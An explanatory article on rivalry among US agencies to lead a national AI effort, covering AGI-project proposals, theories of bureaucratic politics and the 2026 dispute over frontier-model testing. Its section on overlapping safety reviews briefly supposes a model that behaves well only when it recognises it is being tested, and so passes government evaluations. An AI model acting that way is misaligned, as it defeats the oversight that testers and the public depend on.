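# Rivalry among US agencies for control of a national AI effort

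## What a national AI effort is and which agencies could run it

A national AI effort is a programme led by the US federal government to build, test or oversee frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given time. Private companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build those models today, mostly with private money. Since 2024 a growing number of researchers, officials and politicians have argued that the government should take a larger part. Several agencies have a plausible claim to lead the effort: the Defense Department (which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025), the Energy Department, the intelligence agencies, the Commerce Department and the civilian science agencies. The lead agency would have primary authority, budget and responsibility for a mission that the others would still share.

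US agencies have fought in similar ways over atomic energy, space, the human genome and military hacking. Most of the evidence about how a contest over AI might go comes from those disputes, because the most ambitious form of a national AI effort, a government programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), does not exist. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though some definitions are far more demanding.

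### Testing, directing and building

In a testing programme, companies build the models and federal staff examine them for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or designing pathogens. The United States already has such a programme. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with the leading developers. In June 2026, President Trump added classified tests of hacking ability through Executive Order 14409.

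A directed programme would go further. Companies would still build the AI, but the government would steer them with contracts, security requirements, priority access to chips and electricity, and perhaps a shareholding. Parts of this exist too. The Defense Department buys frontier models, and the Energy Department runs an AI-for-science programme called the Genesis Mission, but no federal office directs the leading companies towards a single goal.

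In a state laboratory, the government itself would control the research team, the computers and the finished model, with the aim of building AGI. This is only a proposal. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) covers a scenario in which the US government has brought AGI development under its direct control, and sets out four priorities and seven safety features to reduce the risks.

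Spending alone does not distinguish these forms. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* cites an estimate that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost 0.4 percent of national output at their peaks. That would be about $100 billion a year today, roughly the yearly investment pledged to Project Stargate, a private venture to build data centres for OpenAI. If private investors already spend on that scale, the state would mainly add legal power, secrecy and command, which differ a good deal from one agency to another.

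### Two proposals for a government AGI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave the idea its best-known statement in June 2024 in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, his book-length essay on the approach of AGI. The chapter is mainly a forecast that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his account, each generation of models alarms more people, until a frightening demonstration or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the laboratories leads the government to step in. Congress then appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, the leading companies merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site.

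Aschenbrenner also thinks a government project would be better than leaving the work to private companies. He argues that a start-up cannot keep its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from a determined foreign intelligence service, and that a chief executive should not hold what may be the most powerful weapon in the world when a tested chain of military command exists. He also argues that rival companies will race, whereas a single project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to make its systems safe. That holds only if the project has a lead and its managers choose to use it this way, and Aschenbrenner concedes that he is not confident a government project would be competent.

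His project falls between a directed programme and a state laboratory. He writes that it "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization" and compares it to the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. In a footnote he observes that private firms make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess an assembled one, so his version would be unusually privatised for a weapon of that class. He says little about who in government should run it, beyond proposing Senate confirmation for the key officials, and writes of the project's organisation that "scarcely any attention has gone into figuring this out."

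Critics first challenged the timeline. Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the claim of AGI by 2027 rests on assumptions that need far more scrutiny. A later arrival would weaken the case for haste but leave the arguments about theft and command largely unchanged.

Five months after the essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission endorsed the idea in its 2024 annual report. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on the security effects of trade with China. In the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the commissioners urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. They defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and better than the sharpest human minds at every task, so a model that only matched skilled professionals would not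 qualify.

They asked Congress for broad multiyear contracting authority, with funds, for work with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Agencies need this authority because the law ordinarily forbids them to commit money that Congress has not yet appropriated. The other request was for a "DX" rating for items in the AI supply chain. Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a firm must fill a rated order before its other business, and DX is the highest rating, so a chip maker would have to serve the project ahead of its commercial customers.

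Despite the name, then, the commissioners were describing a directed programme. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that it "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Asked about the danger that humans might lose control of AGI, he said he would rather the US government had it than the Chinese government. That answer does not address whether anyone could control it. The recommendation named no lead agency and mentioned the secretary of defense only as the official who would issue the ratings.

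Congress has not set up such a programme, and the commission has not pressed for one in public. None of the ten recommendations marked as most important in its *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) openly repeats the call for an AGI project. One of the ten, on technology competition with China, is in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot tell whether it repeats the call. In the same report, the commission complained that scattering work on export controls and sanctions over several agencies "dilutes accountability and prioritization" and asked for a single new body to take responsibility for it. It had made no such request for AGI. News coverage of its 2026 report, such as UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), has centred on chips.

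Outside the commission, the debate in 2026 turned to government ownership. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said early in the year that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that he did not think this very likely, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. In June Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a public fund that would take half the stock of the biggest AI companies through a one-time tax, with voting rights and seats on their boards. Black Engineer's *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy* discusses that plan alongside a reported OpenAI suggestion of a 5 percent federal stake. By August the Congressional Research Service had briefed legislators on the subject in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). A shareholding would give the government a vote in what companies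 do without giving it a laboratory or settling which agency would cast the vote.

Opinion on full government control of AI is sharply split. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that every technological revolution eventually provokes demands for such control, and that the country should refuse them again. Ackerman (2026) disagrees in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that oligarchs should not hold a weapon of mass destruction. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies like this one are misdirecting AI policy.

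### How a mission gets an owner

Congress can assign a mission by statute, naming an agency, listing its powers and authorising it to spend. It created NASA this way in 1958, and in 1946 it moved the atomic programme from the Army to a civilian commission. A statute is the most durable form of ownership because it binds later presidents, but it is also the hardest to obtain. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin discusses the Congress that begins in January 2027. He thinks a strong AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but that it would be pretty hard to get the 67 Senate votes and 290 House votes needed to override a presidential veto. He sees an easier path in attaching provisions to bills that Congress has to pass anyway.

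A president can act alone, and faster, by executive order or memorandum. Harry Truman set up the National Security Agency (NSA) inside the Defense Department with a secret memorandum in 1952. But such an order can only direct how agencies use the powers and money they already have. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law. One long-standing statute limits each appropriation to the purposes Congress set for it, and another forbids officials to move funds between accounts unless a law permits it. Trump can therefore tell the Commerce Department to help the NSA design a test, but he cannot give the NSA the money that Congress gave Commerce for its own laboratories.

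The president also depends on Congress for some legal powers. During the Korean War, Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that he could not do so without authority from Congress or the Constitution. That precedent would be an immediate obstacle to a president who tried to take over an AI company by decree. Presidents once had a general power to reorganise agencies, subject to objection by Congress, but Congress let it lapse in 1984.

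Presidents instead look for an existing statute that can support their orders. Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report to the Commerce Department under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the same law that supports the priority ratings. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the pre-release testing in his own order is voluntary.

An order also cannot give an agency more staff. The June 2026 order gave central tasks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Homeland Security Department that defends civilian federal networks. CISA had lost about a third of its workforce in the previous year and was on its third acting director, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 survey by Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices.

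Congress can decide which agency runs a programme through appropriations, without passing a founding law. If it funds the programme in one agency's budget year after year, that agency controls it in practice. Congress can also use a spending bill to restrict what an agency does. Since 2011, for example, it has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China without special clearance.

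The last route is for an agency with a mission and a budget to pay another agency to do the work. The Economy Act of 1932 allows this if the second agency is able to do the task and a commercial firm could not do it as conveniently or cheaply. Any limits Congress put on the money still apply. The Energy Department's laboratories do a great deal of this reimbursable work for the military and the intelligence agencies. A national AI effort could easily work this way, with the Defense Department holding the budget and setting the terms while Energy Department scientists run the machines.

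### The contenders

The Defense Department fights and deters wars. It matters to AI companies mostly as a customer, because it is the dominant buyer of military technology and has a very large research budget. Its Chief Digital and AI Office leads the military's adoption of AI, and its research agency, DARPA, funds work on making AI systems robust and controllable.

The NSA is part of both the Defense Department and the intelligence community. It intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, and its director also commands the military's hacking forces. The NSA's AI Security Center already works with CAISI to evaluate models. The other intelligence agencies mainly study what foreign governments are doing with AI. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates them, and in October 2026 its director also became chair of a new White House task force,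 the Super Intelligence Force.

The Energy Department builds and maintains the country's nuclear warheads and pays for much of its physical science. Its 17 national laboratories, which contractors operate, have some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. According to Horizon, these laboratories were the first to host frontier models in classified settings. Judging by its assets, the department comes closest of all the contenders to having the facilities and equipment for a state laboratory, but nobody has given it the job.

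The Commerce Department promotes American business, and its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the government's authority on measurement. CAISI, which is part of NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the administration renamed it again, as CAISSI, in October 2026. Its agreements with developers are voluntary, but another Commerce office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, can compel companies through export controls. In June 2026 the department used them to restrict foreign access to one frontier model.

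CISA is concerned more narrowly with what hostile users could do to civilian networks with AI. The Treasury, which protects the financial system, became involved most recently. Its secretary, Scott Bessent, took up the issue after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking ability alarmed banks and officials in the spring of 2026.

Civilian science agencies such as the National Science Foundation pay for open research, most of it in universities. They have no part in testing frontier models, though the foundation works with DARPA on an AI research initiative called AI Forge. White House bodies, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, draft policy and settle disputes between agencies, but that office has only a few dozen staff, too few to run a large programme.

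In June 2026 Trump issued a national security memorandum alongside the executive order. Horizon's account of the two documents gives this division of labour:

| Agency | Main tasks from June 2026 |
|---|---|
| NSA | Decides which models count as "covered frontier models"; helps companies to secure their systems |
| Treasury | Co-leads the classified cyber benchmark; runs a clearing house for software flaws |
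| CISA | Co-leads the benchmark; issues binding cyber-defence directives to civilian agencies |
| Defense Department (other than the NSA) | Reviews its rules on autonomous weapons; speeds up purchases of frontier models |
| Energy Department | Commissions high-security computing facilities and an AI test range |
| ODNI | Sets priorities for intelligence on foreign AI |
| Commerce Department | Advises, through NIST, on the benchmark and the voluntary framework |
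| National Science Foundation | None listed |

Horizon points out that few observers would have predicted this line-up six months earlier, when the Treasury had very little to do with AI policy. These agencies are involved because hacking was the first AI ability to frighten Washington, and a comparable shock in biology would probably bring in different ones. Whichever agency wins control would run a national AI effort under its existing secrecy rules, pay scales and clearances, with funding from its usual committees in Congress, and according to its own idea of what its work is for.

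## Why agencies fight over some missions and refuse others

Officials often compete for a new mission, but they also turn missions down. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI for 48 years, kept it out of drug enforcement because he feared the work would corrupt his agents. Theories of bureaucratic politics are meant to explain both kinds of behaviour. In these theories, government decisions result from bargaining among officials, whose views depend partly on the agencies they lead. Most of the theories date from the Cold War and grew out of fights over missiles, bombers and budgets.

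### Allison's three models

*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1969) gives three different explanations for the US decision in October 1962 to blockade Cuba after spy planes found Soviet nuclear missiles there.

In the rational actor model, the analyst treats a country as one person choosing the best means to an end. President Kennedy's advisers considered options from doing nothing to invading. A blockade was firm without being an attack, and it left the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to decide whether to start a fight. In this model, the United States chose the blockade because it was the best option.

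In the organizational process model, a government is a loose alliance of large organisations, each with its own routines. Leaders can start these routines and adjust them slightly, but they can choose only among things that some organisation already knows how to do. Allison's example is the Navy's blockade of Cuba. Kennedy ordered the Navy to move the blockade closer to the island, to give Khrushchev more time to think. Allison infers from the time and place of the first boarding that the destroyers probably stayed on their original line, 500 miles out. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked what the Navy would do if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions, the admiral in charge waved the Navy's regulations at him and shouted that it was all in there. Allison admits that parts of this reconstruction are speculative.

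In the governmental politics model, decisions result from bargaining among individual officials, each with a job, some power and something to lose. Bargaining may produce a policy that none of them wanted. Their power comes from formal authority, expertise and other officials' beliefs about their influence. Regular procedures, which Allison calls action channels, settle much in advance by determining who takes part and who carries out the decision.

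The three models offer different ways to explain why the executive order of June 2026 let the NSA decide which AI models count as "covered". An analyst using the rational actor model would answer that the NSA knows the most about hacking. An analyst of organisational routines would point out that the agency already had classified networks, cleared staff and an AI Security Center, so it could start at once. An analyst of governmental politics would ask who drafted the order and which officials could have blocked it.

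Allison observes that officials usually measure the health of their organisation by its staff and its money. They also care how much their rivals get. In a longer version of the article, he describes how Air Force leaders protested at Kennedy's first defence budget, which raised their funds by about 4 percent but reduced their share of the military total.

### Essence and autonomy

*Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*, by Halperin, Clapp and Kanter, is the standard account of why agencies fight over some missions and refuse others. Morton Halperin, who directed policy planning staffs at the Pentagon and the National Security Council, uses the term "organizational essence" for the dominant group's view of what an agency's missions and capabilities should be. The concept helps explain why the Air Force cared more about some aircraft than others. In the early Cold War, bomber pilots dominated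 the Air Force, and they saw its essence as flying combat aircraft, above all to drop nuclear weapons deep inside the Soviet Union.

Officials fight hardest for whatever serves their agency's essence and neglect the rest. They may still be determined to control a mission they have little interest in carrying out. Air Force leaders gave little money or attention to supporting ground troops, but they did not want the Army to have its own planes for that. Halperin noticed that officials will sometimes accept an unwelcome task only because refusing it would let a rival into their territory. They may also push out a side activity that has grown large enough to threaten the agency's main one.

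The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agencies do not naturally seek to expand. The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012) recounts that he distinguished the staff who do an agency's daily work from the managers above them and the executives at the top, whose job is to guard turf, preserve autonomy and find political support and resources. Wilson defined autonomy as having few rivals and few political constraints, which lets staff develop a clear sense of their purpose. An agency therefore loses more than it gains from extra money that brings new overseers and a confused mission.

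Hoover's attitude to drug cases was one of his examples. Another was the Army, whose leaders helped to create a separate Air Force in 1947 because they did not want the airmen to swamp them. The Social Security Administration, whose staff were used to paying pensions, tried to avoid taking on disability payments, which involve disputed judgements about who can work. Wilson drew from such cases some rules that a prudent executive follows:

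1. Look for tasks that no other agency performs.
2. Fight any agency that tries to perform yours.
3. Avoid tasks that differ much from the agency's core mission.
4. Be wary of joint ventures.
5. Avoid tasks that will divide the agency's supporters or make enemies.
6. Avoid repeating whatever once brought the agency a damaging scandal.

Wilson presented these rules as observations about successful executives, not as laws. They can also conflict, since an unclaimed task is attractive under the first rule but may be unattractive under the fifth.

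### Niskanen's budget-maximising bureau

The economist William Niskanen (1968) assumed in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* that officials try to maximise their agency's total budget, because salary, reputation, power and patronage all rise with it. Even a selfless official needs funds to change things for the better.

His other assumption is that an agency offers the legislature a whole programme for a whole budget, which legislators must accept or reject. A shop, by contrast, sells its goods at a price per item, so a customer can buy fewer. Legislators know what the work is worth to them, but not what it costs. Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* describes how the agency's officials exploit this by finding the largest programme that legislators would barely accept, then exaggerating the cost of any smaller one.

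The algebra is short. Suppose that a testing office carries out Q evaluations of AI models a year. Their total benefit to the legislature is

B = aQ − bQ²

so each extra evaluation is worth less than the one before. The total cost is

C = cQ + dQ²

so each extra evaluation costs more, perhaps because the office runs short of skilled testers. The country does best where the gap between benefit and cost is widest. That gap is (a − c)Q − (b + d)Q², and it peaks at

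Q = (a − c) / 2(b + d).

The budget-maximising office keeps expanding until the benefit only just covers the cost. Setting B equal to C and dividing by Q gives a − bQ = c + dQ, and therefore

Q = (a − c) / (b + d).

This is exactly twice the efficient output. With a = 100, b = 1, c = 20 and d = 1, the efficient number of evaluations is 20, which gives a benefit of 1,600 at a cost of 800, a net gain of 800. The office carries out 40, so benefit and cost are both 2,400 and the net gain is zero. One more evaluation would be worth about 20 and cost about 100. The loss comes from the number of evaluations, even if each one is well run and reasonably priced.

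The office may also waste money. If testing gets cheaper, so that d falls to 0.25, benefit and cost do not become equal until Q reaches 64. But the benefit peaks at Q = 50, and legislators would not pay for more than that. The office therefore stops at 50 and collects 2,500 for work it could do for 1,625. Niskanen called the difference "fat" and observed that the bureau's officials have no reason to find out or reveal their lowest possible cost. He expected new bureaus to watch their costs closely, and old bureaus or those facing a sudden rise in demand to stop doing so. A frightening AI incident could cause such a rise within weeks.

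Niskanen's result depends heavily on the legislature being weak. Conybeare, in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, points out that it holds only if the bureau can charge the legislature the full value of every unit, as a perfectly discriminating monopolist would. Miller and Moe, in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, examined the range of bargains the two sides might strike and found that budget-maximising officials do not necessarily cause overproduction. Legislators can hold hearings and compare prices for ordinary programmes, but secret AI testing would come closer to Niskanen's assumptions, since few legislators could inspect the work and no open market would set a price for it.

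Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, disputed the idea that officials want bigger budgets. In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991) he distinguished an agency's core budget, which pays for its own staff and running costs, from the money it passes on to contractors or other public bodies. A procurement office could double its contracts without improving the pay or prospects of the people at the top. Those officials would still have to work to win the money, and they would share any benefit with everyone else in the agency.

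He argued that senior officials care more about the kind of work they do than about the size of their budgets. They like small, expert, high-status groups close to the centre of power, and they dislike running large routine operations. So they shape their bureaus by keeping the policy work and moving the rest to contractors or separate agencies. For AI, this implies a directed programme, in which a lead agency with a small, prestigious staff steers private developers, rather than a state laboratory. A Niskanen-style official would care less about the form as long as the budget grew.

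### What the theories imply for AI

Nobody has tested these theories on a national AI effort, so these predictions are inference.

Agencies are most likely to fight over testing AI models' hacking abilities. NIST's scientists see their work as measurement, and a frontier model is a new thing to measure. The NSA's staff find weaknesses in software, so a model that is good at this is both a tool and a danger to them. Leaders at either agency could say that the job belongs to their core mission, and a public dispute over testing broke out in 2026.

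No agency is the natural owner of tests of whether a model might escape human control, because none has a dominant profession trained for the work. DARPA pays for research on controllable AI and CAISI has some of the skills, but neither has many staff whose careers depend on this work. On Halperin's account, a lead agency more committed to other missions would keep the job, if only to stop a rival from getting it, but give it little money and few of its best people. The Air Force treated support for ground troops in much the same way.

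Energy Department officials have the most to gain from building a government AGI system, which would extend the familiar work of their weapons laboratories. The Defense Department is a less obvious builder, because officers win promotion by leading forces and the department already buys most of its technology from companies. Its leaders would care more about how the system is used, including which weapons it could control and who could forbid that. They would probably leave construction to others and fight for command of the system, unless another agency seemed about to acquire a weapon they considered theirs.

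Most of the contenders would rather not be responsible for binding safety regulation. The costs would fall on a few rich companies, which would contest every rule. The benefits would be spread across the public, which would hardly notice disasters that didn't happen. A regulator would also be blamed both for products it delayed and for accidents it missed. NIST depends on companies' willingness to cooperate, and enforcement would turn its partners into opponents. The Defense Department would have to police its own suppliers. Within the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security would find the work more familiar, because its staff already enforce export controls against unwilling firms. Congress could still impose the task on a reluctant agency, but the agency's leaders would probably do as little as they could.

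Predictions like these depend on events that the theories do not cover. Before the alarm over Mythos, for example, neither Halperin's nor Wilson's theory would have given a reason to single out the Treasury.

### The case against the theories

A president can overrule any of these agencies. Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, argued that Allison and his followers had forgotten this. The president appoints the heads of the large departments, decides who gets to advise him, influences their budgets and can move a task from one agency to another. Department heads who keep disagreeing with him lose their jobs. Krasner also denied that officials reliably take positions that suit their departments. In the Cuban missile crisis, the secretary of defense was among the more cautious advisers. In the debates over Vietnam in 1966 and 1967, the secretary of defense argued for diplomacy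 and the secretary of state defended the military.

Krasner also worried about democracy. If an uncontrollable "machine" makes policy, voters have no reason to punish a president for it, and he thought this idea gave leaders an excuse for their failures. He accepted that bureaus can get their way when the president is not paying attention. Bendor and Hammond, in their critique twenty years later, cite a 1975 study by Wilfrid Kohl, which similarly found that bureaucratic politics flourished mostly where the president and his aides ignored an issue or had no clear view of it.

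This limits what the theories can explain about AI, though they are still useful. Trump chose the Director of National Intelligence to chair the Super Intelligence Force, and no agency could have vetoed that. But a president will not decide how many testers to hire, which faults count as serious or whether an awkward result goes to Congress, and a programme that runs for years consists largely of such choices. Agency habits should therefore be a better guide to how a lead agency works than to which agency gets the job.

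*Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond 1992) examines the logic of Allison's models. It sorts models of government by whether they have one decision-maker or many, whether the decision-makers share goals, how rational they are and how much they know. Allison's organizational process and governmental politics models can fall into the same category, so it is hard to tell which of them a piece of evidence supports. Bendor and Hammond also criticize his rational actor model as too simple, because it takes little account of uncertainty or of how an opponent might respond. Its failure to explain the blockade proves little if a more sophisticated version could explain it.

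They also showed that fixed routines do not make an organisation predictable. Chess has only six kinds of piece, each with simple moves, yet nobody could play every possible game. An organisation can also be smarter than its members, since it can put many specialists to work on parts of a problem at once. They argued that a president must bargain with subordinates he can dismiss mainly when they have strong friends outside the executive branch, especially in Congress. Subordinates who know more than he does can also influence him, but they would do so quietly, because open bargaining would alert him to what he was missing.

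Their most useful point for AI is the distinction between goals and beliefs. Allison tended to read disagreement as a clash of interests, but people who want the same thing may disagree about how to get it. An NSA analyst who wants secret tests and a NIST scientist who wants published ones may each be generalising from the failures they have seen. Evidence could settle that dispute, whereas a fight over turf would need a bargain or an order. Allison and Philip Zelikow published a revised version of his book in 1999, but Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that it still left some of the conceptual problems unsolved.

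Edward Rhodes tested the theory statistically in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?* (1994). The US Navy has rival communities of aviators, submariners and surface sailors, and its top officer comes from one of them. If officials favour their own group, an aviator in the top post should mean more money for aircraft and a submariner more for submarines. Rhodes found no such pattern in the Navy's budgets. Shared ideas about the Navy's purpose explained its spending better. This counts against the theory, because one would most expect it to hold for a military budget. The finding is less direct evidence about contests between agencies, whose officials belong to different organisations and share no boss below the president. It still suggests watching which ideas about AI take hold in Washington, as well as who holds which post.

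### Whether rivalry does harm

Niskanen thought overlap between agencies was useful, though reformers tend to treat it as waste. He described the habit of merging similar bureaus as "diabolically designed" to reduce competition. He wanted agencies to be free to produce each other's services, with antitrust rules to stop them from dividing up the market. Legislators could then compare prices and move money to the better performer. Miller and Moe doubt that competition would necessarily help.

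The political scientist Martin Landau made a different case for overlap in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). Engineers make reliable machines out of unreliable parts by including spares, and he thought governments should do the same. The US Constitution already did, with its two chambers of Congress, its separate courts and its states. Bendor and Hammond give a formula for the benefit of overlap. If n independent teams each succeed with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With three teams that each have a 60 percent chance, that is about 94 percent. The Navy office that built the Polaris missile used this approach by having several teams work separately on the same vital component.

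The same arithmetic applies to safety reviews. If two agencies each miss 10 percent of a model's faults, and their misses are independent, only 1 percent of the faults will escape both (0.1 × 0.1).

If 30 percent of each agency's misses come from a shared blind spot, both agencies miss the same faults for 3 of the 10 percentage points. The other 7 points are independent, so they add 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.5 percent. The joint miss rate would then be about 3.5 percent, more than three times the rate for independent reviewers. A third agency with the same blind spot would hardly help, because the rate cannot fall below 3 percent.

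The 30 percent is only an illustration, but two agencies could easily share blind spots. They might depend on the same developer for access, hire from the same few universities and borrow each other's test questions. A model that behaved well only when it could recognise a test might pass both agencies' tests.

Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear accidents, thought that adding reviewers could make things worse. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he argued that extra guards could make a nuclear site less safe. Each new guard might be the insider who helps a thief. Guards may also relax because they assume others are watching, and managers who believe a site is well protected may take greater risks with it. The managers who launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 were relying on a backup seal that failed along with the first.

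Every agency that holds a copy of a frontier model adds people who could steal or leak it. The NSA's testers might assume that CAISI had checked for biological dangers, while CAISI's testers assumed that the Energy Department had. A company with two government approvals might release a model sooner than it would have with none.

Overlap is therefore worth paying for when the reviewers use different methods and staff, and one of them is still plainly responsible for the outcome. Wilson's rules suggest that agencies will not arrange this themselves. Executives who fight rivals and distrust joint ventures are more likely to split the field, with hacking going to one agency and biology to another. Several agencies would then test frontier models, but none would check another's work. Overlap survives only if Congress or the president keeps paying for it, as the federal government has done with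 nuclear weapons since 1952, when it opened a second design laboratory to compete with the first.

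## The 2026 contest over who tests frontier AI models

At the start of May 2026, the federal government's main unit for testing frontier models was CAISI, in the Commerce Department. A month later, President Trump signed an executive order that gave other agencies the leading roles in a new testing system. The order, a senator's letter and a few public statements document parts of the episode. Most accounts of the quarrel behind it come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, and some of them probably wanted their own side to look good.

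### Mythos and the missing notice

The alarm began with Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company described as better than people at finding weaknesses in software and at first made available only to selected organisations. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that Mythos found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. By May the NSA was testing Mythos too, according to several people familiar with the matter cited in Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

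Commerce already had a strong claim to the work. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, nearly two fifths of the recommendations in the administration's AI Action Plan involved Commerce, and one of the department's tasks was to create methods for evaluating models. On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, under the new agreements government scientists may test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. Testers want such versions because it is hard to tell whether a model could help with an attack if it refuses to.

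The public notice of these agreements disappeared within a week. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, records that the link was dead on 11 May and later redirected to CAISI's site. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, dates the removal to Friday 8 May and repeats the Washington Post's explanation that it was due to "sensitivity" at the White House. Neither the White House nor the department answered Reuters' questions. Reuters could verify the removal, but the reported motive comes from unnamed sources.

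White House officials also contradicted each other in public. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that the government might test new models much as the Food and Drug Administration tests new drugs, and allow their release once they had proved safe. Within hours Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, wrote on X that the president was not in the business of picking winners and losers.

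On 11 May the Post reported the dispute behind the confusion. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, quoted an unnamed person who called it a "knife fight" between Commerce officials and national security aides. MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026), a reposted summary of the article, reports that ONCD, the White House cyber policy office, had proposed a large centre inside ODNI for evaluating AI models. Commerce officials objected that they already had such a centre.

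Officials also disagreed about whether testing should be compulsory. One of the Post's sources said some people in the intelligence agencies and elsewhere thought it had to be. An ODNI centre with compulsory access could have tested every new model, whereas CAISI could test only those that companies chose to hand over.

### The cancelled signing

By then Trump's aides had spent months preparing an executive order, and he was due to sign it on 21 May. The draft set up a voluntary government review of up to 90 days before a model's release. The Next Web, drawing on a text that Axios obtained, reports that the draft would also have given CAISI a formal mandate. If that is right, CAISI lost far more between the draft and the final order than the final order alone shows.

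Trump called off the signing at the last minute, saying publicly that the order might slow American companies down. Mint reported in September that Wiles had told others David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, had talked him out of signing in a call shortly beforehand. It also reported that Wiles and Bessent, the Treasury secretary, were surprised and unhappy. Bessent feared that AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banks.

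That account comes from unnamed people repeating what Wiles said about a call between two other men. Sacks's public comments are at least consistent with it. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes his post on X after the June signing, in which he called the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying releases. He added that the lawyers who draft executive orders had advised him that these were calendar days, not business days.

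### What Trump signed

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, twelve days after the cancellation. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mentions the Commerce Department only once, in a list of officials whom others must consult, and does not mention CAISI.

| Task | Who leads | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
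| Build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set the threshold for "covered" models | Treasury, NSA, CISA | White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser, Commerce (through NIST) |
| Design a voluntary framework for access to those models | Treasury, NSA, CISA | The same officials |
| Make the "determination" about covered models | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, Director of CISA, other Defense Department officials |
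| Set up a clearing house for software flaws | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA |

The three lead agencies have to ask for NIST's views but don't have to follow them. The NSA Director doesn't have to ask NIST about the determination about covered models.

The wording of that power is ambiguous. The sentence that gives the NSA Director "such a determination" follows one about setting the threshold, designating models and sharing the assessments with developers, so the phrase could refer to more than one of these. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), takes it to mean that the Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. Senator Ted Budd, whose letter to the White House is described below, took it to mean that the Director decides when to share assessments. The two readings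 are compatible, and both put the NSA in charge.

Under the order, companies may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. News reports often describe this period as 30 days before public release. Under the framework, a company that planned to give banks early access as a precaution would have to give the government access first, but it could offer just a week.

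Trump's order also says that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing or advance approval of new models. The clause does not limit powers that come from other laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that at the end of June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that Mythos had adequate safeguards and could be released to companies and agencies. In the same month that his department became an adviser on testing, Lutnick decided who could use the model that had started the dispute. His department's export-control powers did not depend on the order.

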